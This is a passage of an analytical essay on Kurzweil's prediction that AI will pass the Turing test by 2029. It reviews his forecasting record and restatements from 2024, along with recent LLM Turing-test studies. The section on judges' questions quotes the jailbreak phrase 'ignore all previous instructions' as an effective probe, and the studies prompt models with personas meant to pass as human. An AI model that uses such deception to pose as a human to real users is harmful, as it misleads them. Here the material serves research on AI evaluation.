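| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second volunteer group | 30% | 57% | 13% |

"Correct" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

The volunteers' figures have weaknesses too. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that volunteers may not know which products exist, and that vague wording can be read generously or harshly. The total also depends on how one splits a passage. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed forecast about roads counted as one miss and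 one hit.

Self-graded scores as high as Kurzweil's are not unusual. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, a futurist rated 88% of his own forecasts from the 1990s correct or essentially correct.

Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). More than half were clearly false, a considerably worse result than for 2009. He also raised the possibility that Kurzweil gets the facts right and the dates wrong, so that his forecasts for 2009 fit 2019 better. That would still be an achievement for a futurist, but a prediction that came true after the 2029 deadline would not win the bet with Kapor.

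### What the record says about 2029

Most of these predictions are poor evidence of how well Kurzweil can forecast human-level AI. When he predicted small, wireless, wearable computers, he was extending measured trends in size and price, and manufacturers had good reason to build them. He had no similar measure of progress towards a machine that could converse like a person.

The predictions are also far from independent. If computing becomes cheap, dozens of forecasts about phones, cameras and displays come true together, so a long list of hits may reflect one correct judgment about prices.

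An overall score can hide a very low success rate on the hardest forecasts. Suppose that 80 of 100 predictions are fairly easy and come true half the time, while the other 20 need a scientific breakthrough and come true one time in ten:

80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 correct predictions

This hypothetical forecaster has the same 42% score that Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil, but a prediction of human-level AI from them would have about a 10% chance of being right.

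Kurzweil's forecasts about AI itself are more relevant, and their record is mixed. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. But chess programs' ratings rose steadily as computers became faster, so he could extrapolate from that trend. He also expected self-driving cars by 2009, and told Fortune that this forecast was wrong. One reader of Armstrong's first grading thought that Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware and biology, and gave speech recognition and machine translation as examples that came true only shortly before 2020. This is the best evidence in his record for the 2029 forecast, though it is one reader's impression and includes successes that came late.

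Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used Kurzweil's 1999 predictions as one of five case studies of AI forecasting. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Kurzweil had a model only for the hardware. He was also lenient about timing when he graded his own predictions, but the bet has a strict deadline. If a machine first passes in 2031, Kurzweil might call his forecast essentially correct, but Kapor will have won the bet.

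## The 2024 restatement: language models as confirmation (2022 to 2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months tens of millions of people had talked to it about whatever they liked. Kurzweil had spent two decades defending 2029 against experts who thought it far too early, but now some people thought it too late. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, he repeated the prediction and took large language models as a sign that it was on schedule.

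In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Kurzweil said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he still expected computers to pass the Turing test in 2029.

### What the models could do and what they lacked

In the book, Kurzweil lists recent AI achievements, including writing essays, passing bar exams and turning instructions in ordinary language into computer code. He calls the growing range of abilities of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence".

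Two of Kurzweil's examples come from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. According to Blinkist's *The Singularity Is Nearer Book Summary*, the programmer Mckay Wrigley had it answer a question in the style of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, and Kaufman agreed that the reply sounded authentic. Christopher Wink writes in his reading notes on the book that the philosopher Amanda Askell gave GPT-3 John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them, and the model replied with what looked like a new analogy.

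Both are impressive for 2020, but each is a single reply that someone chose to share, while a judge in the bet's test will also see the bad replies. Nobody was trying to make the machine fail, either.

According to Wink's notes, Kurzweil's book acknowledges that the models were still weak in contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. Contextual memory means keeping track of what has come up earlier and how it fits together. Kurzweil's examples of common sense are knowing that a dropped egg will break and that a child who runs through the kitchen in muddy shoes will annoy their parents. Social interaction includes noticing that the other person is joking or upset.

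A good judge would spend the two hours on these things. The memory problem has shrunk the fastest. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, roughly 1,500 words. A two-hour interview of 300 messages, at fifteen words each, comes to 4,500 words, so GPT-3 would have lost the first hour before the second ended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, could take in a million tokens. According to Blinkist's summary, current models lose track after a few paragraphs, but that was already out of date when the book came out. A model can still overlook something in a text it has in full, but the length of the bet's interviews is no longer an obstacle in itself.

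In the book, Kurzweil also wrote that he had expected AI to need "a great variety of intellectual achievements" by 2020 to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he pointed to *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, radiology and drug discovery. That goal is a weak test of his forecast because almost any decade of progress would meet it. In 2001 he had made a more specific forecast, that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and language models do something close to that, a few years late.

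### Playing dumb

Kurzweil argued in the book that a machine will have to seem much less intelligent than it is to pass the Turing test. If it solved every mathematical problem instantly, the judge would know it was a machine. He concluded that by the time AIs can pass, they will have gone "far beyond the best humans in most fields".

The advice to hide superhuman abilities is sound, and Turing gave it in 1950 when he expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a machine without such abilities might also pass. The tiny Llama model that misled 29% of judges in Rahimov and colleagues' side-by-side chats, for example, had no great talent for mathematics to hide.

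Kurzweil needs a separate premise, that a machine will acquire superhuman abilities while learning to converse convincingly. This is fairly plausible for large language models, because the text that teaches them to chat also gives them a wider range of facts than any one person knows. But the premise depends on how developers happen to build these systems and doesn't follow from the rules of the Turing test.

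### From the Turing test to AGI

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date since 1999, but his description of what will happen by then has varied, even within a few weeks in the summer of 2024.

On 14 June he told Science Friday that he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI for 2029. Asked whether it might come earlier, he said he saw no reason to change his prediction but that it "probably will happen sooner than that".

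In the same month, Wired published Steven Levy's interview with Kurzweil. In *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2024) read the interview as a retreat, writing that Kurzweil had let his date slip for the first time, to 2032, and seemed to have replaced general intelligence with the ability to write first-rate poetry. Marcus counted this among several signs that AI's promoters were lowering expectations.

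Kurzweil emailed Marcus on 22 June to say that he had not revised or redefined anything. He still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and he still expected it by 2029. He said that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus (2024) published the email in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, praised Kurzweil for holding to his position and repeated his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

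One of Marcus's readers objected that we have either achieved AGI or we haven't, so a "mere" AGI that falls short in poetry makes no sense. That seems too strict, because most educated people can't write great poetry either, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Kurzweil's answer to Marcus was good under the definition in the email.

A week later, in a Guardian interview with Zoë Corbyn published on 29 June, Kurzweil used a different definition. In the answer that ZME Science quotes, he expected AI to match the most skilled humans in most respects by 2029, but allowed "a few years of transition" for a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophical ideas. He expected AGI at the same time, by which he meant AI that outdoes every human at everything. The interview's introduction, reproduced by Currier (2024), described some of his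 predictions as no longer "so wacky".

These two statements conflict. A system that does everything better than any human would also write better screenplays, so if the best screenwriters stay ahead until 2032, AGI in this sense can't arrive in 2029.

The table sets his descriptions side by side.

| Occasion | What he expected by 2029 |
|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | An AI whose messages people can't tell from a human's |
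| The bet with Kapor, 2002 | A machine that passes after two-hour interviews with three judges |
| *The Singularity is Nearer*, 2024 | A "valid" Turing test, with human command of language and common sense |
| Science Friday, 14 June 2024 | The Turing test, and AGI that can do basically anything a human can |
| Email to Marcus, 22 June 2024 | AGI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can |
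| The Guardian, 29 June 2024 | The level of the best humans in most respects, and AGI that outdoes every human at everything |

Kurzweil never withdrew the Turing test forecast, and some of his versions of AGI require far more than passing the test, so the milestone did not simply get easier, which Marcus at first suspected. Kurzweil's emphasis did shift from the test to AGI. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AGI, but his book, published the same month as the interview, describes the 1999 prediction as one about the Turing test. Few people used the term AGI in 1999.

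Kurzweil could answer that predicting human-level AI is equivalent to predicting that a machine will pass the Turing test, because he thinks only human-level intelligence can pass a valid test. Anyone who doubts that premise has to treat the two predictions as separate, with one harder to fulfill than the other.

The definition in the email to Marcus is harder to meet than the bet's test because it covers things an educated person can do that a two-hour chat doesn't check, such as learning a new job over six weeks. It is easier in that the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human or hide its speed and knowledge. A machine could therefore meet either standard without meeting the other.

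The first of the two Guardian standards, the level of the best humans "in most respects", sets a higher bar within each field. It is also the hardest to score, since Kurzweil didn't say which fields count or how many exceptions he would accept. AGI that outdoes every human at everything is the most demanding standard. It would include every skill the bet requires, because humans can hold a conversation that convinces others they are human.

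The prediction has so many versions that, at the end of 2029, Kurzweil and his critics will probably each be able to cite one that supports them, though only the bet has written conditions and judges.

He has kept to 2029 in more recent interviews. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him from Peter Diamandis's Moonshots podcast, where he contrasted his date with Elon Musk's 2026. He expected many things in 2026 that would "remind us of AGI" but thought people would not yet be convinced, and gave 2027 or 2028 as possibilities. He used the same standard in 1990, when he wanted to wait until no reasonable person familiar with the field still had doubts. The standard is sensible for a historian, but it makes the date depend on how easily skeptics are persuaded.

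He has been less firm about his other well-known date, for "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds a year to life expectancy each year. In 2024 he said at the South by Southwest festival that diligent people would get there by 2029, according to the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). On Science Friday he said between 2029 and 2035, and in a talk collected by LifeArchitect he said around 2032. The chapter also cites his 2009 claim that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

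### Whether cheaper computing produced language models

Kurzweil attributes the success of language models to the falling price of computing, the trend behind his hardware forecast. In a talk transcribed by Coconote, he showed his chart of calculations per second per dollar and said it explained why large language models had "only been feasible for two years". Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* reports that he also pointed to a graph of growing computing power when The New York Times interviewed him in July 2024.

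The book gives the history behind this claim. When Kurzweil studied with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the 1960s, there were two ways to build an intelligent program. In the symbolic approach, people write down the rules an expert would follow. In the connectionist approach, a network of simple units adjusts the strength of its connections until it gives the right answers for a large set of examples.

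Rules run into what Kurzweil calls the complexity ceiling. Any combination of rules may produce an error that none of them produces alone, and n rules can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ten rules give 1,023 combinations, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Even if very few of these cause errors, eventually a new rule creates more errors than it fixes.

The Perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built around 1960, had a single layer of adjustable connections, so it couldn't represent even the rule "one or the other, but not both". When Kurzweil visited him in 1964, Rosenblatt suggested feeding the output of one layer into another, but he had not tried it. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved the limits of single-layer networks, and most of the funding for network research ended. Kurzweil argues that networks with many layers then weren't practical until hardware improved. By his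 figures, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

The best part of Kurzweil's case is that an idea from the 1960s failed on the machines of its day but worked on much faster ones, as someone who believed his chart would have expected. In the notes, Wink credits Kurzweil with seeing early that computation was the important ingredient, while Minsky still looked to better algorithms in the 1990s.

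But cheaper computing accounts for only a small part of the growth. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in the field in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. That is an increase of about 45 million times in ten and a half years. The book has computing power per dollar doubling about every sixteen months, which gives nearly eight doublings in that time, or a factor of about 240. The rest is:

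45,000,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 190,000

Developers achieved that factor of 190,000 by using many more chips and running them for longer. This doesn't contradict Kurzweil's theory, because his 2001 equations allow spending on computing to grow exponentially. But the chart he shows audiences holds spending constant at one dollar, so it leaves out most of the growth in the computing used.

Software mattered as well. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. In early 2022, OpenAI compared GPT-3 with a model less than a hundredth its size that the company had trained further on human examples and ratings, and people preferred the small model's answers. ChatGPT came out of this line of work. At one doubling every sixteen months, computing power per dollar grew less than fourfold between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. That growth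 can't explain why people preferred the much smaller model.

### The predicted route and the actual one

In 2001 and 2002, Kurzweil based the timing of his forecast on progress in reverse engineering the brain. Language models instead learned to converse from text, without brain scanning or the study of brain regions.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil praises connectionism because it "allows you to solve problems without understanding them". In 2001 he had treated understanding as the slow step and allowed the years between hardware parity and 2029 for it.

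Kurzweil has a partial defence, because artificial neural networks do borrow an idea from the brain. His book presents deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for most higher thought. But he also writes that the method was "very abstract" at first, because researchers devised it before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised. They borrowed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s, without the scanners and capillary robots in his timetable.

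Brain mapping has progressed, but on a much smaller scale than Kurzweil expected. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google described a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in about 75,000 of its neurons.

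Kurzweil had expected complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections in the 2020s. Researchers took 38 years to get from mapping the worm to mapping the fly. The number of neurons doubled about nine times, or once every four years and a few months. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, another nineteen doublings. To finish by the end of 2029, researchers would have to double the size of their maps about every three months. Two animals don't establish a trend, and the work has sped up lately, but nothing suggests it will go that fast. Even with a map of the connections, researchers would still be far from knowing how a brain region works.

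So the date looks good today because a different method succeeded. If AI had depended on reverse engineering, 2029 would now look hopeless.

Like Kurzweil, Marcus had put his hopes in brain research, including projects to simulate whole brains, but "the breakthroughs came from somewhere else entirely", according to a comment on the Lifeboat Foundation site about an old interview with Marcus.

However, Kurzweil's 2002 reply to Kapor predicted that a machine would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites, which closely describes what language models train on. In 2001 he had also mentioned large neural networks that read the world's books as one possible route. Kapor thought book learning was only a thin layer on top of experience, but models trained on large amounts of text, with no experience, turned out to converse far better than his argument would suggest.

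However, Kurzweil had the order wrong. He thought the machine would master basic language before it started to read, presumably because reverse engineering would have supplied the basic language. In practice, language models mastered language by reading. He also never used his prediction about reading to work out a date. The prediction deserves credit as a forecast of where a machine's knowledge would come from, but it is much weaker evidence that he knew when the machine would arrive.

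Kurzweil could reply that the law of accelerating returns never depended on one method, because when one technology stalls another takes over, and a forecaster can trust the overall trend without knowing which it will be. This reply has some merit, since he did list several routes, but a theory that any route would confirm is hard to refute before the deadline. The success of language models supports his general optimism about the 2020s but lends little weight to forecasts that still rely on the older reasoning, such as his claim that tiny robots will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s.

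Reviewers were divided. Smith's review, *The Singularity is Nearer*, which shares the book's title, saw Kurzweil's record as a reason to take him seriously. Hawkins, in *The many and the singularity*, thought the book "seems to gloat" about how right Kurzweil had been. A hostile review reposted by Newskira objected to his division of cosmic history into six epochs, the fifth of which starts when a machine passes the Turing test, but one can reject the epochs and still accept the 2029 date. The New Republic's headline, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, is about right for the 2029 prediction, since he was roughly right about when machines would talk well but mostly wrong about how they would come to do it.

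### 2029 beside other forecasts

Kurzweil also treats shifts in other people's forecasts as confirmation. In the book he cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' answers pointed to human-level machine intelligence around 2060. While he was writing early drafts, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it matched his date of 2029, and later it briefly reached 2026, which he joked put him "in the slow-timelines camp".

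Kurzweil explains the experts' surprise with a story about Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT. In October 2014, Poggio said that describing the content of an image was one of the hardest things a machine could do, and he thought it was at least two decades away. The next month, Google presented a system that did it, and Poggio then questioned whether this was true intelligence. Kurzweil thinks people generally belittle an achievement as soon as a machine manages it.

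Poggio's forecast was badly wrong, which is a fair warning to sceptics. But he had assumed that describing images would require another round of basic research into intelligence, and it didn't. Passing the Turing test might not require it either, in which case a pass would prove less than Kurzweil thinks.

Forecasts made in 2026 range over more than twenty years, largely because they define the event differently.

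| Forecast | Date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's email to Marcus | by 2029 | AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system that passes a text-only Turing test of the Loebner Prize kind, does well on a language puzzle and school mathematics, and learns an Atari game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car |
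| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions in July 2026. The second question is the most relevant to the bet, because its Turing test also lasts two hours and has judges who try to expose the machine. Its date of 2032 is not a direct forecast of the bet's outcome, though, because a single system has to meet all the question's conditions, and the model car may well be the last one met.

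The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and without that condition the dates would be even later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived. However, the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

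Its definition is also stricter than the one in Kurzweil's email, since a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation is far more capable than an educated human. It is closer to what he told the Guardian. He expects AI to reach that level by 2029, while these panels expect it around the middle of the century.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extrapolates from a measured trend, as Kurzweil does, but it measures what AI systems achieve instead of how fast their hardware runs. It tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Kurzweil had no such measure of software progress in 2001, and this was the main gap in his argument. But the tasks are mostly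 in programming and related work, so even a perfect forecast of this trend would not settle Kapor's question of whether a machine can talk convincingly about an invented childhood for two hours.

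## Whether current systems would pass the bet's test: experiments from 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a Turing test with two-hour interviews, with expert judges, or with a model released in 2026. In experiments on language models, judges typically have between two and 15 minutes, and most are students or paid volunteers. These experiments show fairly clearly that a machine can pass a short test, but whether one could pass the bet's test remains a matter of inference.

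*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment, an online game called "Human or Not?" that about 1.5 million people played. Each player chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a language model, and players recognised the models 60% of the time. In a five-minute test, also with one partner at a time, judges recognised GPT-4 in 46% of 100 games and the newer GPT-4o in 24% of 63. Both models had instructions to play a human character.

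### Five minutes with a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used the harder three-party test, with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people hired through the website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human foil. The judge held both conversations side by side on a split screen and had five minutes in total.

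They analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge asked each candidate about four questions before choosing.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a version of ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check that judges could catch a weak program. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human and useful facts such as recent news. In others, they also received a persona prompt telling them to act like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa after trying five prompts and seven models.

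The table gives the win rates, meaning how often the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

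Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human nearly three times out of four when it used the persona, but only half as often when it didn't.

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient in small studies, where it is hard to show that a win rate is below 50%. GPT-4.5 without a persona played only 76 games on Prolific, so any win rate above about 41% would count as a pass, and it won 42%. GPT-4.5 with the persona didn't need a lenient rule, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

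The students caught every system more often than the Prolific workers did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could check whether a candidate knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. The bet's judges may not know the foils, but the rules don't stop the committee from choosing judges and foils from the same city or profession, which would give the judges a similar advantage.

Rahimov and colleagues object that participants in this experiment switched between judging and being judged, that they earned nothing extra for a correct answer, and that nearly a quarter of the judges who met ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, took it for the human. These are fair reasons to think that many judges were not trying very hard. But some judges chose ELIZA because they found it rude or sarcastic and didn't expect that from an AI.

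A win rate above 50% doesn't show that something went wrong, though Rahimov and colleagues also argue that it does, because a machine should never win more than half its games. The judges got no feedback between rounds, so a judge who wrongly believed that machines never use slang could make the same mistake in every game.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a fifteen-minute version because five minutes is very short. They recruited 205 people on Prolific, who played 396 games and could not end them early. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

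GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), making it the third system to reach 50%. LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's lead over the human foils was only marginally significant.

LLaMa scored 56% in both the five-minute and fifteen-minute tests, but the five-minute figure includes the students, who were better judges. Among Prolific workers alone, LLaMa fell from 65% in the five-minute test to 56% in the fifteen-minute test, and ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically convincing by itself, but the two are similar in size, as one would expect if extra time helps judges a little. However, judges in the fifteen-minute games who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

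GPT-5's result is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved in five-minute games on Prolific. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the longer games or the change of model could explain the difference.

### No time limit

Temtsin and colleagues ran their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, following Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each candidate, and the human candidate sat in another room. The judge had no time limit and gave a verdict by putting a note marked "HUMAN" on one laptop and a note marked "COMPUTER" on the other.

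They also ran Turing's original man-woman game, to get the comparison he had asked for. After exclusions, each game had 37 rounds:

| Game | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo imitates a human | 36 | 1 |
| A man imitates a woman | 16 | 21 |

(One sentence in their results swaps the two figures, but their abstract and statistics agree with the table.)

GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's standard. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim a system has passed, and suggest that short time limits may explain other researchers' positive results.

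Their data give little support to the explanation about time. The games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as those in Jones and Bergen's longer version, in which GPT-5 did well. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all four games that ended within five minutes.

The model and its instructions explain the difference better. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, which they chose over GPT-4 because it cost less. They told it to be a student, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, ask few questions, and make frequent grammatical errors, though few students write both formally and ungrammatically. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o without a persona also lost about four games in five, even with a five-minute limit.

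Temtsin and colleagues also describe a seven-minute test by another researcher, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. That researcher gave the model a 0.98% chance of passing the Turing test, but that figure is the probability that judges would be right in exactly nine of ten games (10/1,024) if they couldn't tell the difference and were guessing.

These two negative results show that an older model with a poor disguise fails against attentive judges. They don't cast much doubt on the later results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

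### Which questions exposed the machines

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types and checked how often the judges who used each type were right. Judges made small talk about topics like the candidate's job or daily routine in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

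The most accurate judges typed nonsense, hit random keys, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

Few judges used the odd methods, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the methods worked or whether better judges happened to choose them. Researchers would have to assign strategies to judges at random to find out. The methods could plausibly work because a persona prompt describes how to chat, but not how a bored teenager would react to a string of nonsense.

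In explaining their choices, the judges most often mentioned writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They tended to be right when they noticed how a candidate handled questions, for example that it always answered with another question. They were also more often right when they judged a candidate to be human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know".

That last clue supports Kurzweil's point that a machine has to play dumb. A model can quite easily follow an instruction to be bad at mathematics, but it has more difficulty identifying which of the thousands of facts it can produce a 19-year-old would not know.

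People who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better at spotting the machine. This suggests that familiarity alone will not make someone a good judge for the bet. The result is weaker evidence about people who have practised with feedback, whom nobody has tested.

### Imitating one particular person

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, asked a machine to pass for a specific person among his friends, a harder task than the bet sets. In their "Personal Imitation Game", a judge who knows the target has up to ten minutes to decide which of two players is the target and which is the impersonator.

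The first rounds of the game involved only people, in groups of three who knew each other. The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, barely better than guessing.

They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an impersonator of the paper's lead author. The system could search 434,085 messages from eleven years of his conversations, and its instructions included a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years.

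Judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and in 7 of 20 against the author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Unlike the judges in the bet, who will be looking for a machine, these judges didn't know that one was playing, and only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected it.

The friends' reasons for doubting the system are more informative than the scores. It overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and an identical greeting three times. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't argue back, and the friend thought the author would have. One friend noticed that it used "let's gooooo" too early, since the author tends to say it at the end of a conversation.

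Some of these clues depend on knowing the man, and the bet's judges will not know the foils. But anyone can notice the repetition, which began within ten minutes even though the system's instructions prohibited repeated messages.

### The experiments beside the bet

The table compares these tests with the conditions in Kurzweil's rules. Each experiment's result is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human (or, in the Personal Imitation Game, as the target).

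| Test | Length | Judges | Foils per game | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | 2 hours with each candidate | 3, no required skills | 3 | 2 of 3 judges say human, and median rank matches or beats 2 of 3 foils | No test yet |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | 5 minutes for both candidates | Students and Prolific workers | 1 | Not significantly below 50% | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 15 minutes for both | Prolific workers | 1 | Not significantly below 50% | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa 56% |
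| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, average 14 minutes | University community, no computer scientists or philosophers | 1 | Judges wrong as often as in the man-woman game | GPT-4-Turbo 3% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes for both | Crowd workers with a bonus | 1 | None fixed | Llama 3.2 1B with persona 29% |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | Friends of the target | 1, the target himself | None fixed | Gemini 1.5 Pro 35% |

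The largest difference from the bet's test is length. In Jones and Bergen's longer test, the judge divided fifteen minutes between two candidates, or seven and a half minutes each. The bet allows two hours with each candidate, sixteen times as long. At the same pace, a judge would exchange about 350 messages with each candidate instead of 22.

The scoring also differs, but it is possible to translate a win rate against one person into a rough chance of passing under the bet's rules. Jones and Bergen did not do this, and it takes some assumptions. Suppose that a judge prefers the machine to any given foil s times as often as the reverse. GPT-5's 89 wins and 61 losses give s = 89/61, or about 1.46. If the same ratio holds when a judge ranks one machine and three foils, then:

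chance of ranking the machine most human = s/(s + 3)

chance of ranking it second = 3/(s + 3) × s/(s + 2)

For GPT-5 these are 33% and 28%, so a judge would put it in the top half 61% of the time. The next table applies the bet's two pass conditions under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for a perfect imitation. A system needs two passes in three trials to pass a session.

| Win rate against one person | Passes a trial | Passes a session |
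|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 40% | 39% | 34% |
| 50% | 56% | 59% |
| 59% (GPT-5, fifteen minutes) | 72% | 80% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5, five minutes) | 89% | 97% |

If GPT-5 did as well in two-hour interviews with the bet's judges as it did in fifteen minutes with Prolific workers, it would probably win the bet for Kurzweil. The result therefore depends less on the scoring rules than on how far the win rate would fall with more time, better judges and better human foils. A machine whose win rate fell from 59% to 40% would go from a strong favourite to an underdog.

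### What two hours and skilled judges would change

No experiment measures this, but I infer that more time would probably lower the machine's chances. When conversations with Prolific workers went from five minutes to fifteen, LLaMa's win rate fell by about nine points. A further sixteenfold increase is about two and a half more triplings. If each tripling lowered the rate by another nine points, LLaMa would win about a third of its comparisons and GPT-5 slightly more, and either would pass a trial roughly three times in ten. This extrapolates from two noisy measurements, so it shows only that a large fall is possible.

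There are better reasons than this arithmetic to expect a fall. A verbal habit that seems natural after four questions looks mechanical when repeated over a hundred. A two-hour interview also allows tests that don't fit in a short chat, such as inventing a word early on and seeing whether the candidate picks it up, or returning to a childhood story and asking about it from another character's point of view.

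The persona would also be less convincing in the bet's test. A shy teenager who writes in slang has an excuse for short, vague answers, and five minutes is too short for a judge to probe them. Jones and Bergen had earlier told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to be young, not very knowledgeable and bad at mathematics, a persona that Temtsin and colleagues compare with Eugene Goostman's. Over two hours, a candidate who never says anything of substance will start to look suspicious, or at least less human than three foils who do.

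Skilled judges would use their time better. They could try nonsense and jailbreaks from the start, which few of Jones and Bergen's judges thought to do. Better foils would also help the judges. The foils in Jones and Bergen's experiments were students and paid volunteers who got no bonus for being convincing. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

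Some considerations favour the machine. Jones and Bergen selected their prompt for short games, but anyone preparing a machine for the bet could tune it for long ones. Developers can also train a model to respond to jailbreak attempts with the confusion or annoyance a person would show. Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5, though a more capable model isn't necessarily a better mimic, as GPT-4.5's results without a persona show.

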